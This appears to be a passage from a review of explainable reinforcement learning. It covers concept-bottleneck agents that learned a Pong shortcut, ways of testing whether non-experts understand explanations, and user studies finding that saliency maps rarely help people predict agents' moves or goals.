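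*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes this design from one that applies attention directly to patches of the raw image. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) takes the second approach. For each patch, its agent divides one vote among all the patches, then passes only the K patches with the highest totals to its controller. With fewer than 4,000 parameters, the agent averaged 914 points in a car-racing game, where 900 counts as solved, and 1,125 in a game based on Doom, where the threshold is 750. In the racing game, it mostly selected the edges of the track, and its selection shifted to the bend before the car turned.

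The discarded patches can still affect the action because they vote on which patches are selected. Suppose K is 1, and patch A has 1.6 votes to patch B's 1.0. Patch C has given 0.6 of its vote to A and 0.2 to B. If the image in C changes so that it gives 0.1 to A and 0.7 to B, then B has 1.5 votes to A's 1.1, and the controller receives B instead of A. So although the controller receives only the selected patches, they aren't a sufficient set for the whole policy.

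A square patch also has no name, so a person has to work out what it contains. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) replaces the arbitrary squares with proto-objects, which are more meaningful regions of the image and give the agent fewer items to choose from. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) instead builds attention into the part of the network that extracts features from the image, so designers can add it to many types of agent with few other changes.

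### Pong agents that watched the wrong paddle

A concept bottleneck goes further by restricting the policy to quantities that people have named. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built three-stage agents called SCoBots. The first stage lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position and size. The second computes relations between the objects, such as distance and speed, using human-written formulas. The third is a decision tree that chooses the action. They first trained a small network for this stage, then replaced it with a tree trained to imitate it. Because the tree itself chooses the actions, its branches are the agent's actual reasons. In a skiing game, for example, the agent steered right because the left flag was more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

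On nine Atari games, SCoBots played about as well as ordinary networks. In Pong, however, the tree showed that the agent used an odd strategy, positioning its paddle mainly by comparing its height with that of the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, and Delfosse and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.996 between their heights. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide.

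To test this, they made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The SCoBots' scores fell to the level of random play, and so did those of ordinary networks that play from pixels. Yet saliency maps of those networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seem like sensible things to track in Pong.

The maps weren't necessarily wrong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain that the agent uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height. The agent could still need the ball to judge how soon it will arrive, in which case all three objects matter. A highlighted ball therefore doesn't establish that the agent is tracking the ball's height.

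Hiding a paddle, like blurring, creates an unfamiliar screen. Another version of the test avoids this by keeping the paddle visible but freezing it whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. Blüml and colleagues report that this also lowers the agents' scores. The evidence that the SCoBots rely on the opponent's paddle is stronger, because anyone can read the comparison between paddles in the tree.

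The problem was also easy to fix because this agent, unlike an ordinary network, has a list of named inputs that can be edited. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list and retrained the agent. The new agent could play with the opponent visible or hidden, and it scored 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before.

But someone has to provide the list of inputs. Delfosse and colleagues read the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory. When they simulated a less reliable detector, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, a neural-network version of the agent still learned well in every game except Kangaroo. The choice of relations matters more for trees than for neural networks. Without the relations, the tree agents did worse in six of the nine games, while the neural-network agents did clearly worse in only one, because a network can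 compute distances itself. Some information, such as the maze in Ms. Pacman, doesn't fit the format.

### Whether named inputs prevent shortcuts

The Pong agents relied on a shortcut even though all their inputs had names. To find out how common such shortcuts are, Blüml and colleagues changed Atari games in ways that should make them easier or leave the difficulty the same. In Freeway, for instance, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in one changed version all the cars are stationary. People who had practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes did better on the changed version in 13 of 15 games. The artificial agents mostly did worse. Even IMPALA, one of the strongest, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

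SCoBots lost the least performance of all the agents, about 20% overall. Like the other agents that read a list of objects, they were unaffected by changes of colour. But most changes to how a game works still caused large drops for all of these agents. So named inputs seem to reduce reliance on shortcuts without preventing it, and their main advantage is that a person can find the shortcut and remove it.

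That advantage depends on each input containing only what its name suggests. A distance computed by a formula meets this condition, but many newer agents use neural networks to estimate their concepts. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a component which predicts a concept accurately may also encode other information. A number labelled "ball is moving left" could contain some information about the opponent's paddle, and the policy could use it. They propose a training penalty that removes information unrelated to the concept from the component.

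*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses estimated concepts of this kind. Its networks recognise each concept with at least 95% accuracy in Pong, Boxing and the grid world MiniGrid, and at least 85% for the concepts about velocity in a pole-balancing task. The policy receives the networks' raw scores instead of rounded yes-or-no answers, to preserve information. This may improve its play, but it also allows the leakage that Almudévar and colleagues describe. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) moves further from named inputs by having teams of agents learn the concepts themselves. Somebody then has to work out what each learned concept means before it can explain anything to a non-expert.

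## What it means for a non-expert to understand an explanation

Mu and colleagues built their two-step policy partly because, they write, non-experts generally find explanations of reinforcement-learning agents hard to understand. For this claim about people, they cite *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018), a survey of methods for explaining machine-learning models in general, rather than an experiment with human participants.

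### Tracing the claim

Du and colleagues argue that researchers have designed explanations around their own intuitions instead of the needs of end users. The usual output is a list of scores, one for each feature. A developer can use such a list for debugging, but they expect it to overwhelm a lay user with redundant information. They suggest four kinds of explanation that might work better, mostly using the example of a person whose mortgage application has failed:

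- A contrastive explanation tells the applicant why the bank refused them when it accepted their neighbour.
- A selective explanation gives only the top two reasons, such as a poor credit history and a low ratio of income to debt.
- A credible explanation fits what people already know about mortgages.
- A conversational explanation suits the person receiving it, which for a lay user may mean speaking instead of showing a chart.

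They rely on a review of social-science research on how people explain things to one another and a textbook about interpretable machine learning. They report no test of whether lay users understand one format better than another, and none of their examples involves a reinforcement-learning agent. The claim that Mu and colleagues repeat is therefore a plausible hypothesis rather than a finding about reinforcement-learning agents.

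Making explanations credible could also backfire. Few players would have believed the true explanation of how some agents played Pong, which was that they watched the opponent's paddle. Du and colleagues recognise that an explanation may seem wrong either because it misdescribes the model or because the model relies on the wrong evidence. In the second case, people most need to see the explanation even though they find it hard to believe.

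### Different tasks test different kinds of understanding

To test the hypothesis, we have to decide what a person who understands an explanation should be able to do. The table lists six possibilities, each with a question a researcher could ask about the cooking agent.

| What "understanding" means | Task | Question about the cooking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what the agent will do | Predict the next action | Will it dice the potato or slice it? |
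| Knowing how it decides | Describe its method | How does it choose what to cut? |
| Knowing what it is trying to achieve | Name its goal | Does it want to finish the meal or only to collect ingredients? |
| Knowing where it goes wrong | Find a defect | Does it ever ignore the recipe? |
| Knowing how good it is | Choose the better agent | Which of these two agents should do the cooking? |
| Feeling that one understands | Rate one's own understanding | How well did you understand it, from 1 to 5? |

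Predicting the next action is the easiest of these tasks to set and score. However, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the action may be easy to guess, and that one correct prediction reveals little about an agent that takes thousands of actions. The test also can't be used with explanations that mention the next action, because they would give away the answer.

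Researchers who test understanding by asking people to describe how an agent works need a scheme for marking the descriptions. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, asked people to describe the steps in an agent's method after watching it play a simple strategy game. People earned 25% for each of four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score. They gained a little extra for subtleties, such as that it maximises its *future* score, and lost a little for errors, such as saying that it tries to protect its own health. Two researchers independently marked a fifth of the answers and agreed more than 80% of the time, so one of them marked the rest.

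To ask about goals, researchers need several agents with different known rewards, as in the Ms. Pacman study. A question about the next few moves would often be more useful to a developer. Gyevnar and Towers suggest asking what the agent's sub-goal is, such as crossing the nearest bridge, but they know of no objective way to determine it.

Testing whether people can find an agent's defects works best when the agent has a known defect, as the one in the strategy game did. During training it sometimes attacked its own side at random, and it learned to predict the resulting penalties. After training the random attacks stopped, but it still predicted the penalties, even when it was attacking an enemy. Only 8 of the 124 participants mentioned this. Nobody had asked them to look for faults, so more might have found it if prompted.

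Gyevnar and Towers treat debugging and teamwork between people and agents as the two main uses of explanations. Yet none of the five measures they list for debugging directly tests whether people can find a bug. The closest one is asking people which change to the state would make the agent act differently. For the agent that dices everything, a good question would be whether it would still dice the potato if the recipe called for slices. People who believe it follows the recipe would wrongly answer no, even though they could correctly predict its actions in nearly every ordinary game.

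Towers and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained agents on rewards ranging from sensible to irrational and asked people which of two agents was better. This resembles the decision a buyer has to make. But a person may choose correctly just by noticing that one agent keeps losing, without understanding how either works.

People's ratings of their own understanding are the least reliable measure of it. In the Ms. Pacman study, people rated their understanding about the same with the video (3.56 out of 5) as with the sentence describing the next action (3.50), but they identified the goal nearly twice as often with the video.

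### Passing one test and failing another

The experiment by Anderson and colleagues shows that two of these tests can give opposite results. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four objects. Participants predicted which one, then saw what the agent did. One group received no explanation, and another received every explanation the researchers had prepared. By the end, the group with every explanation described the agent's method significantly better than the group with none. Yet at decision points 6, 9 and 11, the group with every explanation predicted the agent's choice least accurately of all the groups, and the group with none predicted it most accurately.

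The participants' comments suggest that a person could pass the prediction test without being able to describe how the agent decides. At point 6, one person without explanations correctly predicted the target because it had the lowest health of all the enemies, while some people who had seen every explanation tried to use all of that information and chose wrongly. But the agent didn't follow a rule of attacking the weakest enemy, and people who relied on that rule at points 4 and 10 were wrong.

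These are group results, so they don't show that the same individuals described the agent well and predicted it badly. The researchers also chose the three points after seeing the results, and chance may have contributed. Still, the two scores measure different abilities, and which one matters depends on the person's job, since someone working beside a robot has to know where it will move next and an accident investigator has to know why it moved.

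### Mental models and three principles

Psychologists call a person's internal picture of how something works a mental model. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes functional models, which are enough to use a thing, from structural models, which include how and why it works. A person with a functional model of the cooking agent might know that it will dice whatever it holds once it has a knife. A person with a structural model would also know that it does this because nearly all its training recipes asked for dicing.

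A mental model is hard to measure directly, as *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, so researchers infer it from tasks like those above. Anderson and colleagues expected a good mental model to let people understand an agent's behaviour and a very good one to let them predict it. But their results show that people can sometimes predict an action without first understanding the agent's behaviour.

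Mental models can also be hard to correct. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study of a program that predicted when office workers would be available. When users saw evidence against their idea of how the program worked, they often tried to make the evidence fit, so a misleading first explanation may do lasting harm.

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, set out three principles for explanations that help people build accurate models:

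- Be sound: everything in the explanation should be true of the system.
- Be complete: the explanation should not omit important information about the system.
- Don't overwhelm: people should still be able to follow it and want to.

Soundness is close to faithfulness. For the two-step policy, an explanation that mentions only (potato, needs, diced) is sound but incomplete, because it omits three other edges that the policy counts and the earlier step in which a network selected cutting as the action. Explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree makes the explanation less sound. Showing only the top 10 of a model's 10,000 features makes it less complete.

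A researcher can check the first two principles by comparing the explanation with the system, but only a test with people can show whether an explanation overwhelms them. In a 2013 study, Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people without a computer-science background explanations of a music recommender. The people who received the soundest and most complete explanations achieved three of the four highest scores for their mental models, although the researchers had expected a moderate amount of detail to work best.

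That result is weak evidence against Du and colleagues' assumption that a full explanation will overwhelm lay users. The study had only seventeen people in four groups, and it tested a music recommender, which doesn't act in sequences as an agent does. Participants were scored on correct statements minus incorrect ones, which may favour people who have read more and so have more to say.

Selective explanations are deliberately incomplete, so the advice from Du and colleagues conflicts with the second principle. Choosing a system simple enough to explain in full can avoid this conflict. Kulesza and colleagues did this in 2015 with a program that sorts messages into folders. It used a simple classifier and a limited set of words. People who saw its explanations understood it 52% better than people who used a conventional version, and they corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. The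 two-step policy applies a similar idea to an agent, but only to half of each decision.

### Who counts as a non-expert

In the thesis *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, a non-expert is someone who lacks training in machine learning and uses the system's predictions in their own tasks. Few participants in these studies meet the second condition. They judge a game-playing agent for anywhere from a few minutes to an hour or two, and nothing in their own work depends on it.

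Anderson and colleagues recruited students at Oregon State University and excluded computer-science majors and anyone who had taken a course in AI. About half of the 124 participants were engineering students, and 78% had played strategy games for at least 10 hours. Each received a 20-minute tutorial before the laboratory session. The participants were new to AI but well prepared for the task, so people with less preparation might find the same explanations harder.

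Towers and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. All were native English speakers in North America or the UK who had at least finished secondary school. The median participant spent 14 minutes answering questions about four kinds of explanation. The researchers didn't exclude people who knew about AI, but they asked participants about their AI knowledge, age, gender, education and familiarity with the game. Together, these characteristics accounted for only about 22% of the variation in accuracy.

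Domain specialists, such as chess masters or doctors, may know nothing about neural networks but can see at once whether a reason makes sense for the task. Their knowledge of the task helps them fill gaps in an explanation, but it could also lead them to assume that the agent reasons as they do. Saulières describes a widely used scheme that separates tests with specialists from tests with lay people, and both from measures that involve no people. A result from one group may not hold for another.

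Screening narrows the sample further. Towers and colleagues began with two questions to check that people understood the survey, and removed anyone who got both wrong. This is reasonable, because someone who misunderstands the task can't tell us much about the explanation, but it probably removes the people who would have struggled most. Suppose a quarter of the people who start a study fail the screening, and would otherwise have guessed at random among four answers. An accuracy of 53% among the people who remain would then correspond to 46% among everyone who started.

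Participants who pass screening may still misunderstand the task. Several people in the Ms. Pacman study commented that the survey or the explanations had confused them. Towers and colleagues also had no attention checks later in the survey, so some wrong answers may reflect haste or poor instructions.

### How often researchers test people

Most researchers who propose a way to explain agents don't test it on anyone. Towers and colleagues report that the 2024 version of the survey by Milani and colleagues covered 74 papers, of which only 16 (22%) included a user study. In a newer and larger count of papers published up to 2024, Saulières found user studies in 55 of 238 (23%). Saulières also gives 55 as the number of papers that compare their method with another, so one of the two figures could be a mistake. Some of these user studies tested experts, so the share of papers that tested non-experts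 is probably lower still.

Gyevnar and Towers object that even researchers who consult people often ask only for opinions, then present high ratings as proof that the explanation works. Ratings can depend on who answers and how the question is worded. They would rather measure whether an explanation is actionable, meaning that it affects what people do. This definition is slightly too broad, because a misleading explanation can also affect what people do. Most of the tests they propose for debugging avoid this problem because those tests have right answers.

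They call such measures objective, although people still provide the answers. The term can cause confusion because *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* uses "objective assessment" for measures that need no people, such as the agent's rewards. An explanation could score well on those measures without anyone understanding it.

Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that receives no explanation. If the cooking agent dices in 90% of the test cases, people can score 90% by always answering "dice". Without a comparison group, a researcher might credit the explanation for that score. Response time is also easy to measure, but a fast answer doesn't necessarily mean the explanation was clear. When people in the Ms. Pacman study saw only the agent's next action, their correct answers tended to take longer than their wrong ones, perhaps because they were thinking about what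 the action was for.

Gyevnar and Towers would still collect ratings alongside the objective measures, because ratings can help predict whether people will adopt a system and can reveal overconfidence. When shown the sentence describing the next action, people marked 48 answers "very confident", but only 20.8% of those answers were right, slightly worse than guessing.

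## Whether highlighted inputs help non-experts

Since 2018, researchers have asked people to use saliency maps to spot a flawed agent, predict an agent's next move, describe its strategy and identify its goal. The first results were encouraging, but larger experiments have mostly found little or no benefit. Part of the difference comes from the tasks. A saliency map shows where the influential inputs are, which helps answer some questions much more directly than others.

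### Spotting an agent that reads the answer

Greydanus and colleagues built an agent with a known flaw. They trained it to imitate an expert Breakout player and added a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the screen. The brightness of these pixels showed which action the expert would take, so the agent could do well using the hint alone. For another agent, they filled the pixels with random values, so it had to rely on the rest of the screen. Both agents reached at least human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play.

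Thirty-one students at Oregon State University watched videos of the two agents, first without saliency maps and then with them. Each time, they judged which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| The normal agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent that used the hint | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. The students also named the visual information that they thought the flawed agent mainly used. Before they saw the maps, 67.7% chose the ball, and afterwards the same percentage chose the hint pixels.

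No group watched the plain videos twice, so some students may have changed their answers just because they had another look. Also, only 26 students picked an agent the second time, and 18 of them were right. Tossing a coin 26 times would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The switch from the ball to the hint pixels is harder to explain by chance or a second look.

However, this flaw was unusually easy to recognise. Hint pixels have no role in Breakout, so anyone who notices that the agent attends to them can tell that something is wrong.

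### Matching maps to scenes and predicting moves

Iyer and colleagues tested their object saliency maps for Ms. Pacman on 40 participants at the University of Pittsburgh.

In the matching task, people watched a five-second clip twice, then judged whether three saliency maps came from that clip. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. The wrong maps came from clips in which Ms. Pacman was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so people couldn't rely on her position alone. People must be able to match a map to a scene before they can use it as an explanation, but they could do this without learning why the agent moved as it did.

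The prediction task was harder. Each clip stopped just before an important move. Half the participants then saw three screenshots and the other half saw three saliency maps. The screenshot group predicted 56.5% of the moves and the map group 58.0%, which isn't a significant difference.

This result is slightly better for the maps than it looks, because they left out the maze walls and didn't show what each object was. But that also means the experiment tested the maps as a substitute for the screen. Normally a person would see the map laid over the game, and might do better with both.

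The averages also hide large differences between scenes. In one, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some dots. 75% of the screenshot group expected it to go for the cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down, citing the highlighted dots as the reason. The screenshot group did better in another scene. Maps might therefore help most when the agent's priorities differ from a human player's, although Iyer and colleagues singled out these scenes only after seeing the results.

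### Hints for chess players

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players with ratings between 1600 and 2000, which is a good club standard. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of three methods.

| | No map | SARFA | Method of Greydanus and colleagues | Method of Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time (seconds) | 77.5 | 67.0 | 71.0 | 102.3 |

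SARFA's maps raised players' success rate on chess puzzles by about 16 percentage points. But the maps highlight the pieces involved in the chess engine's move, which in a puzzle is the solution, so a good map works as a hint. The players may have solved more puzzles without learning anything about how the engine chooses its moves.

The maps from the other two methods seem to have hurt players' performance. Players solved far fewer puzzles with them than with no map, presumably because they trusted the highlighting and studied the wrong pieces. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent. Puri and colleagues write that the maps from Iyer and colleagues' method were marginally better than no map, but those maps rank last on both measures in their own figures. Swapping the figures for the two older methods wouldn't fix this, since both are below the 56.67% for no map.

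These players were also experienced at the task. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess might not see why a highlighted bishop matters.

### Saliency maps with and without predicted rewards

Anderson and colleagues ran a more careful experiment, in which they randomly assigned 124 participants to four groups by session. Everyone saw the strategy game and the agent's actions. One group saw nothing else, one also saw saliency maps, one also saw bars showing the agent's predictions of different kinds of reward, and one saw both maps and bars. They described the maps to participants as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall".

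The program made a separate map for each of five properties of the objects on the screen, such as their health, their size and whether they were friends or enemies. It made each map by changing only that property, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring the effect on the agent's predictions. This avoids the unfamiliar images that blurring creates.

After 14 decisions, participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

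| Comparison of description scores | p-value |
|---|---|
| People who saw both explanations, against people who saw neither | .005 |
| Everyone who saw reward bars, against everyone who did not | .0123 |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps, against everyone who did not | .0858 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. Researchers usually require it to be below .05, so the effect of saliency maps was only marginally significant. That result may also partly reflect reward bars, which many of the people who saw maps also saw. Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with neither.

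The descriptions give some idea of what each explanation contributed. Fifteen people noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen saliency maps. About half of all participants saw maps, so we would expect seven or eight even if the maps made no difference. The evidence for the reward bars is much stronger. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. All eight people who noticed that the agent expected penalties it would never receive had also seen them.

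Participants also had to predict each attack. They saw the explanation only after predicting, so explanations could help only if participants had learned something general from earlier decisions. None of the groups improved during the session.

How well people predicted the agent's actions depended more on the situation than on the explanation they saw. At four decision points, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, which left little room for explanations to help. At two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and every group did no better than guessing. At one of these, everyone who had seen only the reward bars was wrong. Some of the people who had seen both explanations were right, and one of them reasoned that the agent would pay attention to its own health, which the maps had shown.

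But seeing both explanations was also a burden. Anderson and colleagues estimated how long the group with both should take by adding the extra time each explanation took on its own to the time of the group without explanations. The group took longer than this estimate at every decision point. It also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, even though everyone had at least eight minutes per decision. One participant found it "confusing all around to figure out the main factor".

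### Adding maps to a summary of the agent's play

Anderson and colleagues chose which decisions people saw. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested whether that choice matters more than the maps of highlighted inputs. They trained three Ms. Pacman agents: one rewarded by the ordinary score, one rewarded only for eating power pills, and one given an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. They made short video summaries of each agent's play.

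Some summaries showed typical moments, chosen at random. Others showed important moments, where the agent's best action was worth much more than its second-best, and avoided repeating moments that looked alike. Half the summaries of each kind had a green saliency map over the game. This made four groups, with 133 participants in all, most of whom had no training in AI.

Participants selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy. They gained points for objects the researchers considered relevant and lost points for the others. They also compared the agents in pairs, chose the one they would want to play on their behalf, and earned a bonus if they picked the better player.

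| Moments shown | Saliency map | Average score for selecting objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Typical | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Seeing important moments instead of typical ones improved people's object scores, with or without saliency maps. It also helped people without maps choose the better agent. The maps did not significantly improve results on either task, though their effect was closest to significance when people chose between agents after seeing typical moments (p = .062). Among people who saw important moments, those with maps scored higher on their descriptions of the agents' strategies (2.13 versus 1.50), but this difference was not significant either (p = .088).

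Even these near misses are weaker evidence than they look, because the tests appear to be one-sided, meaning they checked only for an improvement. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double both p-values. The one-sided tests could also miss harm. Adding maps to typical moments halved the object score, and the test for improvement gave a p-value of .965. A test for harm would give about .035, so the maps may have misled people there.

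People who saw the maps did write more often that the agent paid attention to the area around Ms. Pacman. The summaries of important moments were better at showing what the agent was trying to do.

Many participants hardly used the maps. When they explained their answers about an agent's strategy, fewer than a third of their explanations mentioned the green highlighting, and some complained that it was hard to follow in a moving video. In pilot tests, an agent that hadn't yet learned what was important spread its attention over many areas, and people mistook this for a sign of a good agent because it seemed to be considering more information.

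Specialists may find the maps easier to use. Seventeen of the people who chose between agents had taken an AI course or done AI research. Those with maps averaged 2.25 or 2.5 correct choices out of three, depending on the group, while those who saw only the important moments averaged 1.6. With four or five people per group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Huber and colleagues contrast their results with earlier experiments on image classifiers, in which saliency maps helped people predict a network's answer, though only to about 60% accuracy. A viewer can guess that a classifier will answer "dog" if the map highlights a dog, but a map that highlights a ghost doesn't show whether the agent will chase it, avoid it or go round it to reach something else.

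### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues tested this further step directly. Their Ms. Pacman agents had four goals:

- **Eat dots:** one point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** one point for each of either.
- **Survive:** half a point for every time step survived.
- **Lose a life:** a loss of half a point for every time step survived.

They included the last goal because someone debugging an agent needs to recognise irrational behaviour too. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions with each type of explanation, giving 400 answers per type. They also rated their confidence in every answer and, at the end, how well each explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal.

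| Explanation | Correct | Answers given with confidence | Correct when confident | Rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 271 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 180 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 220 | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 188 | 24% | 3.23 |

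Guessing would give 25%, so the saliency maps did not help with this task. There also doesn't seem to have been a small group who could read them. If everyone had guessed, about 68 people would have answered at least one of the four questions correctly, and about five would have answered three or more correctly. The actual numbers were 67 and five.

With saliency maps, people were right about as often as if they had guessed, yet they were confident or very confident in nearly half of their answers. They also rated their understanding higher with the maps than with the description of expected rewards, although they did worse with the maps.

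Ratings can also fail to show that an explanation helped. In the experiment reported in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), explanations that people could act on significantly improved their scores, but their ratings didn't differ significantly from those of people who received empty explanations or none.

People given the description of expected rewards did better than guessing mainly because of one goal. Their accuracy was 50.5% for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative expected rewards. For the other three goals, they did little better than chance. The video helped people recognise all four goals, with accuracy between 40.5% and 69.3%.

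### Whether people and the network disagree about what matters

Towers and colleagues noticed that with saliency maps, participants' most common answer was wrong for every goal. They suggest that the features people associate with a goal differ from those the network uses. Someone who sees the dots highlighted may conclude that the agent's goal is to eat them, when the network is using them for something else.

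This is plausible, and Huber and colleagues saw signs of it in their own agents. Their maps didn't help people tell the three agents' goals apart, and the researchers concluded that the agents weren't paying direct attention to those goals. An agent rewarded only for power pills may still base most of its decisions on what is next to Ms. Pacman.

The pattern of wrong answers is weak evidence for a consistent disagreement. If people had chosen at random, a wrong answer would have been the most common for all four goals about 32% of the time (0.75 to the fourth power). The clearest error was mistaking the agent whose goal was to lose a life for the one whose goal was to eat dots, which people did in 37 of 100 answers. That is more than guessing would usually produce, but people may have assumed that Ms. Pacman eats dots. When they saw only a sentence about the next action, they also favoured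 eating dots and surviving, choosing one of these goals in 255 of 400 answers.

Better agents might produce maps that are easier to read. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 2021 study in which agents' attention gradually moved closer to where people look as the agents improved at Atari games. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that their agents sometimes played badly and that longer training might help, though it might not help when the agent's goal is one that few human players have pursued, such as dying quickly.

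The experiment was also limited to one game and one saliency method, with only four questions per person for each explanation. No group saw the game without an explanation, so we don't know how often people could have identified the goal from the screen alone. SARFA may be a poor choice for this comparison because it is sensitive to the size of rewards, which differed between the four goals.

### Whether a goal is a fair thing to ask about

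A saliency map explains a single decision, while an agent's goal shows across many decisions. Puri and colleagues acknowledged in the original SARFA paper that such maps give no direct insight into a model's general behaviour. The video had a large advantage because it showed the agent continuing to play, so people could watch it chase or avoid ghosts. People given the sentence about the next action, which also concerned a single decision, did only slightly better than guessing.

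So this experiment alone doesn't show that saliency maps are worse than videos. A fairer test would ask about the decision that the map explains. But maps haven't done much better on such questions. Iyer and colleagues found that people predicted the next move about equally well from maps and screenshots. Huber and colleagues found that maps didn't help people select the objects that mattered to an agent, although the scoring for that task partly reflected the agents' goals.

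However, Atrey and colleagues found that researchers often use saliency maps to explain an agent's behaviour. Asking people to do the same is a fair test of how the maps are used in practice, even if they weren't designed for that purpose.

The overconfidence matters in either case, because if a map can't reveal an agent's goal, people should realise that they don't know it, yet many felt sure. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) treats reading too much into an explanation as a problem to correct. It describes an online experiment on credit-limit decisions in which some of the 316 participants saw only an explanation, some also saw a statement of what it covered, and some had a conversational guide to help them interpret it.

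No experiment from 2026 seems to have repeated these tests of saliency maps for reinforcement-learning agents with non-experts. *CoAX* (2026) has a suitable design, in which 335 people predicted an AI system's decisions with feature scores or with no explanation, but the system wasn't a reinforcement-learning agent. In *ReShap* (2026), people work out an Atari agent's action from a readable policy instead of a saliency map. New saliency methods are also still published without human tests. For example, *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) leaves user studies to future work.

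### Doctors and lists of important measurements

Doctors are a useful comparison, because researchers have tested them on decisions from their own work.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses for patients with sepsis. In the experiment, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed intravenous fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. In some cases they saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw the system's recommendation, either alone or with the five most important measurements.

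The recommendation alone changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, compared with what doctors prescribed for the same patients without it. When the list of measurements accompanied the recommendation, the average change was 85 millilitres an hour. For the other drug, the two changes were the same to two decimal places. The list therefore had no extra influence, and doctors who rated it more useful weren't more likely to follow the advice.

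More influence wouldn't necessarily have been better, since a good explanation should also help a doctor reject bad advice. The list wasn't well suited to that either. The system sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group, and the list gave the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. These help explain why the patient was in that group, but they don't show which measurements would have to change for the system to recommend a different dose. Some doctors said the chosen measurements made little physiological sense.

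*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment on whether doctors turn to explanations when the advice is unsafe. Nineteen doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while they treated a mannequin in a simulated ward. The researchers invented the recommendations and made some unsafe. A nearby screen showed each recommendation with four explanations, including a list of important features.

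The doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, but the experiment was too small to tell whether that difference was real. All four explanations appeared together, so the experiment also can't show how doctors would have used the list of features on its own.

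Highlighting may be more useful to doctors when it shows something about the patient rather than the system. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, which also concerns decisions about sepsis, reports that flagging a patient's unusual features helped clinicians revise their first assessment once they were open to other options. Doctors can check an unusual blood pressure by examining the patient, but they can't easily check whether a policy gave it too much weight.

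### Tasks that highlighting can help with

Saliency maps have helped people most when the question was which part of the screen an agent attended to. People could see that an agent attended to the hint pixels or the area around Ms. Pacman. The maps did not reliably help them predict the agent's next move or identify its goal, which also required working out what the agent would do with the highlighted information.

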